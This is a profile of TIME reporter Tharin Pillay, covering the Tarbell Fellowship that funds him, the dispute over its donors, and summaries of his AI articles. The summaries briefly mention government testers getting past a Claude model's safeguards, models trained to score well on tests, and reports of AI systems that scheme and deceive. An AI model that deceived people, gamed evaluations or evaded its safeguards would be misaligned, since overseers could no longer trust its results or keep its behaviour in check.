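# Tharin Pillay: career and work as an AI reporter at TIME

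## His background, his post at TIME and the fellowship that supports it

Tharin Pillay is a journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for TIME, the American news magazine. His TIME staff page, *Tharin Pillay*, lists him as an editorial fellow and describes him as interested in how AI and other digital technologies "are changing us". An editorial fellowship is usually a fixed-term post for an early-career journalist. Pillay's support comes from the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme that teaches reporters about AI and then pays for them to work at an established news outlet.

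He also writes a Substack newsletter, *Echoes & Chimes*. Its listing in the newsletter directory Reletter describes him as a "writer, researcher, and reporter" and gives nearly the same statement of interests as at TIME. Reletter lists 23 issues, all free and roughly monthly. Recent ones include essays on AI, film criticism and poems.

The public professional sources that name Pillay don't list his education, earlier employers, the year of his fellowship or when he joined TIME, and none mentions a later job.

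Most of the dates come from his bylines. The earliest in *Artificial Intelligence*, TIME's running list of its coverage, is on an article about open and closed AI models from 5 November 2024, so he was writing for TIME by then and may have started earlier. A copy of his staff page from 7 September 2026 showed 46 articles, the newest from 15 June. That twelve-week gap is weak evidence that he had left, because his three latest articles had come out six to eight weeks apart and TIME still described Tarbell's support in the present tense.

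### From application to newsroom

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit behind the fellowship, in 2022, after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities. On Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to fund, the center says it also makes grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for original reporting, runs residencies for senior writers, and publishes Transformer, an outlet for AI news and analysis.

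The Center argues that all this is needed partly because thinly staffed newsrooms put off expensive investigations, and even keen technology desks tend to follow model releases and funding deals and neglect slower developments such as research findings or Chinese policy. It also thinks few journalists have looked closely at the evidence that advanced AI could endanger whole societies, and it wants newsrooms to treat AI with at least the urgency they give to climate change.

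The fellowship is competitive. Lynette Bye reports in *AI Journalist*, a page about her work, that she was one of eight fellows in 2024, chosen from more than 500 candidates. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's later recruitment notice, *Tarbell is hiring for 3 roles*, gives an initial pool of more than 1,000. Staff review the applications, grade writing samples without knowing who wrote them, and interview the most promising candidates.

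Selected fellows take a ten-week course, AI Journalism Fundamentals, before they enter a newsroom. They also attend a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. The programme brings in expert speakers, and experienced journalists give the fellows feedback on their work. During the nine-month placement, fellows work as AI reporters at a host outlet and live on a stipend from the Center.

TIME took fellows in both 2024 and 2025. The magazine had four on staff over several years, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor. Tani found that editors at The Verge, a technology site, treat fellows largely as junior employees.

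The terms have changed from one intake to the next. The website Wavuti (2023) reposted the call for the 2024 fellowship. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism advertised the 2025 round on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The 2026 terms appear in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) and in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026), a notice for business journalists.

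| Intake | Programme dates | Training | Placement | Stipend | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | January to December 2024 | Study group on AI governance and technical fundamentals; two-week summit in Oxford | Nine months | Up to $50,000 | Wavuti |
| 2025 | June 2025 to June 2026 | Ten-week course; one-week summit in San Francisco | September 2025 to May 2026 | Up to $50,000 | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism |
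| 2026 | 8 June 2026 to 31 May 2027 | Ten-week course; one-week summit in the San Francisco Bay Area | September 2026 to May 2027 | $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows; $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows | Roush; Tarbell Center for AI Journalism |

Some 2025 fellows may have received more than the call offered, since the Center's Manifund page for donors, last revised in September 2025, listed a stipend of up to $70,000. For 2026, the early-career stipend depends on where the fellow lives, and the senior tier is for people with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. The Center had planned to take 20 fellows in 2026, five of them senior, after taking 16 in 2025.

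A placement can run longer than nine months. In the 2025 call, the Center offered to fund extensions up to 24 months if there was "mutual interest". It has paid for some former fellows to stay at their host outlets for another 12 months. Others freelance or have left journalism. Of the former full-time fellows, 42 percent have moved into journalism jobs at what the Center calls leading outlets.

Pillay's TIME bylines run from November 2024 to June 2026, a little over nineteen months, which is about twice a standard placement. He may have received an extension, he may have written for TIME before winning the fellowship, or his funding may have ended before TIME updated his biography. The dates do not identify his intake either, because November 2024 falls within the 2024 programme, while his articles from the following autumn and winter coincide with the 2025 placements. The Center's Manifund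 page does not resolve this, since the only TIME fellow among its six examples is Harry Booth.

### The Center's donors

The Center pays the fellows, so its donors matter to anyone who reads their work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that manages the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The foundation, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been a main funder of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard badly managed AI as a threat to human survival.

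Several of the smaller donors share that outlook. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical review of the programme, reports that two of them, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also offered to match up to $200,000 in public donations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* has a longer and more mixed list of funders, which includes the EA (effective altruism) Infrastructure Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but also the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and a few individuals.

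The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism puts some limits on whose money it takes. On the donation site Every.org, it rules out anonymous gifts above $10,000. In September 2026 it returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research, a trading firm at the centre of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The refund was small compared with the $6.4 million the Center had been trying to raise for its 2026 plans.

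The host newsroom is supposed to make all editorial decisions. Crosson told Semafor that the Center keeps a strict firewall between its funding and the fellows' output and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company also told Tani that fellows answer to the editors of the outlet they work for. Tani cites nobody at TIME on this. Bye, a fellow, tells her readers that Open Philanthropy helps fund the programme and that neither it nor Tarbell controls what she writes. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* contains a similar promise for the Center's own publication, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Even the Washington Examiner accepts that fellows' articles go through the same fact-checking as everything else their hosts publish.

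Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, used to be TIME's executive editor. She told Semafor that the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions. TIME discloses on Pillay's staff page that the Tarbell Fellowship supports him, but the short biography there does not name the Center's donors.

### The dispute over outside funding

The arrangement drew little public attention until the autumn of 2025, when NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, it objected to the funding rather than the reporting, because the journalist was a Tarbell fellow and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, had donated to Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor, and Crosson said the company was trying to discredit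 reporters instead of addressing their findings.

The complaint about disclosure was fair, because a reader of a story about a nonprofit's dispute with OpenAI would want to know that the nonprofit had helped fund the reporter's pay. NBC in effect conceded the point by adding a sentence to the end of the article, but the facts in the article did not change.

The Washington Examiner made a broader charge, that donors who fear AI are paying to place reporters who then amplify those fears. Its review of articles by the 2025 fellows found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent subjects. It also listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, data security and data centres' electricity use. However, the article does not count stories by subject or compare them with what other reporters at the same outlets wrote about AI in the same months. Technology desks routinely cover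 most of these subjects. The Examiner also notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter towards bad news, whoever paid the salary. It found some favourable stories too, such as one in the South China Morning Post about a Chinese company that had made its research more efficient with AI.

Its stronger points are about scale and money. By its count, the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 (Bye counts eight) to 16 in 2025, while newsrooms were cutting staff. NBC took on its fellow one month before announcing large layoffs. Tani describes critics who put the same worry more bluntly, saying that news organisations are accepting free labour and tilting their coverage in return.

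Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. But he thinks editors should hesitate before taking in journalists paid by an outside organisation with a view on the subject, especially when public trust in the media is so low. Semafor itself took a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, then ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

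The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has mostly defended itself against the charge of interfering in coverage, and its critics have produced no example of a donor or Tarbell employee shaping a story. Selection is the harder problem, because a firewall can keep donors out of an editor's decisions but does not affect who applies for the fellowship or who wins it. In its 2025 call for applications, the Center wrote that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It also recommended journalism to people who want to reduce those risks, saying that reporters can hold AI companies to account and draw attention to particular policy proposals and safety standards. This differs from the statement on the Center's website, quoted by the Examiner, that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

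The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the first is about whom the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism hopes to attract and the second is about how it chooses among applicants. Blind grading of writing samples gives the second some support. Still, an advertisement that appeals to worried people will probably attract more of them, however fairly the Center grades their work. For the next intake, the Center instead asked for people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology.

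There is little evidence on whether any of this makes the journalism worse. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have approached for articles, recommended a $10,000 donation on the Center's Manifund page. He wrote that the fellows he had dealt with had read the research paper before they called, pressed him on the limitations of the work, and produced articles with far fewer factual errors than he was used to. His first-hand account is useful, but he works in the field that the critics accuse the programme of favouring. Neither Tani nor the Examiner names Pillay or points to an article of his, so their criticism applies to him only as a member of the programme.

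## What he has reported for TIME

Pillay's earliest known TIME byline is on an exclusive he wrote with Harry Booth about California's AI safety bill. It was published on 7 August 2024, three months before the November article mentioned earlier. TIME states in the credits of a separate project that the two "joined TIME as Tarbell fellows". The 2025 programme started in June 2025, so Pillay almost certainly belonged to the 2024 intake. His known bylines span 22 months.

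Only the latest 15 of the 46 articles on his staff page are visible. Six earlier ones appear elsewhere. The titles of the other 25, all from before 23 October 2025, are unknown.

### Regulation and safety tests, 2024 and 2025

In the August 2024 exclusive, *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill*, Pillay and Booth (2024) reported on a letter, shared only with TIME, in which four professors urged California's legislative leaders and governor to back SB 1047, a bill Senator Scott Wiener had introduced that February. Pillay and Booth explained that the bill would make companies test large models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. It would cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used computing power above a set threshold. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had told TIME in June that no existing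 system met both conditions.

The signatories were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and complained that sandwich shops face more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. They answered the charge that the bill would hold back innovation by saying that it applied only to the largest models, that big developers had already promised many of the same measures, and that rules in Europe and China were stricter. They also considered it light-touch, because companies would assess their own risks and need no licence.

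Pillay and Booth also reported the opposition's case. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website asking citizens to write to the legislature against the bill, and critics said it would harm open-source developers and help China. Pillay and Booth named Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li among the opponents and disclosed that Andreessen Horowitz had funded her startup. Bengio and Lessig emailed comments to TIME, while the opponents' views in the article come only from positions they had already taken in public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

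On 8 November, three days after the US presidential election, the two reporters shared a byline again on *What Donald Trump's Win Means For AI* (Booth and Pillay, 2024), about what the new administration might do. Trump had described AI as a race with China in which environmental concerns could hold the United States back. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told TIME that Trump might roll back regulations to speed up building data centres, power supplies and, above all, chip factories. Some analysts thought Trump was unlikely to repeal the CHIPS Act, which subsidises US chip manufacturing, although his campaign had sometimes attacked it.

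Pillay wrote a third policy article with his colleague Andrew R. Chow. Chow's author page lists it as *Trump's H-1B Reform Could Harm U.S. Tech*, dated 23 September 2025. H-1B visas let American employers hire skilled workers from abroad. According to the summary, Trump's new $100,000 fee could push these workers to other countries and hamper advanced research.

His most detailed early article, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024), is about how researchers find out what AI models can do. Two recent events prompted the article, which was published on Christmas Eve. In November, the research institute Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the available models scored 2 percent. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2 percent.

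Pillay compared this with AI's progress on earlier tests. AI systems took five years to surpass humans on ImageNet, an image-recognition challenge from 2010. They took about one year to solve GLUE, a language test from 2018, and no more than two years to match humans on its harder successor.

He then explained why good tests are hard to build. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told him that making a test more scientifically rigorous often makes it less realistic. The answers may also have been in a model's training data, and a developer may train a model specifically to do well on a test. FrontierMath keeps nearly all of its roughly 300 questions private to keep them out of training data. Many of the answers are 30-digit numbers, so guessing does not help. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch estimated that about a tenth of the problems had incorrect solutions.

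RE-Bench, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Humans usually won when they had enough time. The agents did best when given between half an hour and two hours, after which they tended to get stuck on early mistakes. They beat the best humans in the study on one task, making code run faster on specialised hardware, though METR cautioned that its participants might not represent the best engineers available. Pillay also covered tests that models still failed, such as SimpleBench, whose questions an average high-school student would find easy.

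The last part of the article is about policy. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. No binding rule required outside testing of leading models. Hobbhahn called such a rule "basically a no-brainer" and said that AI companies should eventually pay for the tests because the companies create the risk. Pillay himself concludes that evaluations are underfunded given their importance as an early warning.

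All five people Pillay interviewed work for organisations that build evaluations, which gives them an interest in that conclusion. The article does not quote any AI company responding to the case for compulsory testing. Hobbhahn later praised the Tarbell fellows who had approached him, and he may well have had Pillay in mind, though he did not name him.

The scores in the article are far out of date. Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath in 2025.

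The two remaining early articles are about AI companies and their models. One, from 5 November 2024, compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. The other, *How Sam Altman Is Thinking About AGI and Superintelligence*, is about how the head of OpenAI views AI that would match or exceed human abilities. TIME lists it without a date, near a review of 2024, so it probably dates from around the start of 2025.

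Pillay also worked on at least one large group project, apparently an edition of the TIME100 AI, the magazine's list of influential people in the field. TIME credits him as one of 13 reporters, alongside Booth and Chow, but the credits don't show which profiles he worked on. The credits also name the Tarbell Fellowship's main funder, which his staff page does not.

### The latest 15 articles

From October 2025 the record is continuous. The table sorts the 15 articles on TIME's staff page by headline and summary.

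| Subject or form | Article | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI minds, personality, emotion and effects on users | *What Happens When Your Favorite Chatbot Dies?* | 7 November 2025 |
| | *Why Experts Can’t Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* | 22 January 2026 |
| | *The Unregulated Rise of Emotionally Intelligent AI* | 19 February 2026 |
| | *Why AI Systems Develop Personalities* | 12 March 2026 |
| | *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* | 4 May 2026 |
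| | *AI Doesn't Feel. So Why Does It Have Something Like Emotions?* | 15 June 2026 |
| AI agents and what models can do | *Inside the AI Village Where Bots Collaborate—and Compete* | 4 November 2025 |
| | *Why the World's Best AIs Are Bad at Pokémon* | 13 January 2026 |
| | *What Is Moltbook, the AI-Only Social Network Going Viral?* | 3 February 2026 |
| | *What Happens When AI Agents Work in Teams* | 27 February 2026 |
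| Legislation | *A New Bill Would Prohibit Minors from Using AI Chatbots* | 28 October 2025 |
| Interviews and events | *At TIME100 Impact Dinner, Leaders Discuss AI and the Future of Fashion* | 23 October 2025 |
| | *Teaching AI to See—and Shape—Reality* | 9 December 2025 |
| | *CEO of the Year Neal Mohan Discusses YouTube’s Cultural Dominance* | 11 December 2025 |
| Year-end list | *4 of the Strangest AI Moments in 2025* | 28 December 2025 |

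The groups contain six, four, one, three and one articles, though two of the placements are debatable. The February article on emotionally intelligent AI discusses whether people can trust the companies behind it, so it could also count as regulation coverage. *Teaching AI to See—and Shape—Reality* is about Fei-Fei Li's startup, World Labs, which is trying to build virtual worlds with AI, so it could be grouped with the articles on what models can do.

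The 7 November article covers people who form emotional bonds with chatbots, and how companies such as Anthropic are responding. It is the only one of the 15 whose web address marks it as part of In the Loop, TIME's newsletter about AI.

#### The GUARD Act

Pillay's article on the GUARD Act appeared on 28 October 2025, the day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, presented the bill at a press conference. Three other senators joined them, as did parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides or self-harm. The bill has three main parts, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), published by Hawley's office. It would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose AI for minors solicits or produces sexual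 content.

TIME's headline for Pillay's article, *A New Bill Would Prohibit Minors from Using AI Chatbots*, describes a broader ban than the bill proposes. The bill would ban minors only from using AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. For chatbots in general, it would require companies to check users' ages, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Pillay's.

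The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. That month, a different group of senators introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental controls that vary with a child's age.

#### The AI Village and other agents

A week after the GUARD Act article, Pillay wrote about the AI Village, an experiment in which the nonprofit Sage brought together models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The article describes how the models worked with and against one another.

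He returned to groups of AI agents twice in February 2026. He first wrote about Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network whose users are AI agents, and then about agents that organise themselves into digital teams, which TIME presented as a step beyond the chatbot. His January article looked at the limits of single models, describing how advanced systems struggled with a 1990s Pokémon game for the Game Boy. The article's summary calls the game "a surprisingly revealing" test.

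#### Whether AI has a mind

For TIME's *Why Experts Can’t Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind*, Pillay drew on six researchers, most of them philosophers. He opens with Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, who told an audience of spiritually minded engineers in India that minds and intelligence come in degrees and can emerge even in computers. The engineers liked the idea when applied to cells but not to machines, and Levin received angry emails, including one from a holy man. Anthropic had just published a new constitution for its model Claude, and in the announcement the company called sophisticated AIs "a genuinely new kind of entity".

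Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel told Pillay that people differ over whether minds are rare or common in the universe, and Pillay adds that their answer often depends on what they mean by "mind". Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has written about octopus intelligence, said that, in a minimal sense, a thing has a mind if it is clearly separate from its surroundings and can process information. A single-celled organism would qualify and a plant probably would not, though he sees no sharp line. Levin would say that both plants and AI have minds.

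Others tie having a mind to consciousness. Susan Schneider, who once held a NASA chair, explained that consciousness usually means either the capacity for self-reflection or the ability to feel. The philosopher Carol Cleland takes it to mean self-reflection. In 2005 she would have denied that a mind could exist in silicon, but reports of AI systems that scheme and deceive shocked her, and she told Pillay, "Now I just don't know."

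Levin thinks people suffer from "mind-blindness", recognising only minds that work on their own scale. He compares them to physicists who, before they understood electromagnetism, treated light, lightning and magnetism as separate things and did not know the rest of the spectrum existed. Rob Long, who directs a research organisation on AI consciousness, argued more modestly that saying AI is "just" crunching numbers settles nothing, because one could equally say that living things are just replicating proteins.

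The experts also disagreed about whether AI could be alive. Schneider cited NASA's definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, which excludes software. Cleland agreed that computers are not living things. Schwitzgebel wanted a looser concept that could include future AI systems and C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*.

Pillay gives his own views as well as quoting sources. He writes that AI "arguably has a mind in the minimal sense" but that the evidence for consciousness in current systems is much weaker. He also states that these systems are intelligent and can act towards goals, but are neither conscious nor alive. He describes the minimal mind as existing only in flashes, while chips compute a reply, and doesn't attribute this idea to any of his sources. He also recommends Godfrey-Smith's comparison of AI systems to sourdough, as artifacts that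 people culture instead of building piece by piece.

His claim that few experts deny that future AI could have a mind needs more support than the article gives it. He offers no survey, and six people are too few to show what a field believes.

Pillay ends the article by pointing out that companies train chatbots to play a helpful character, so their behaviour may hide what the underlying system is like. Anthropic admits that it does not fully control that character. Pillay returned to the subject in March with an article on why the personalities of models such as Gemini and Claude can drift. In June he wrote about AI and emotion, using Jane Goodall's work on animal intelligence as a comparison.

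### From policy towards minds and agents

Pillay has written about AI risk and governance since his first known article, which is about a safety bill. Of his six known articles from before October 2025, three are about government policy and a fourth is about safety tests. Of the latest 15, only the GUARD Act article is mainly about policy, though the February article on emotionally intelligent AI could also count. All eight of his 2026 articles are about either AI minds and users or agents and capabilities.

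The early sample is small, though, with only six of the 31 articles he had published by then. It is probably also lopsided, because advocacy groups keep lists of coverage related to their work. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, included the article on Trump's win in its 2024 impact report. If most of the other 25 articles are about chatbots and new products, his interests may have changed very little.

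Those gaps do not explain the shift within the latest 15 articles, because the page lists every article from that period. But the period is only eight months, and his editors may have chosen some of the subjects. He also still writes about risk when covering other topics. His article on AI minds, for example, cites research on models that lie and scheme. He appears to have covered risk and regulation from the start and, by 2026, to have treated them as one subject among several.
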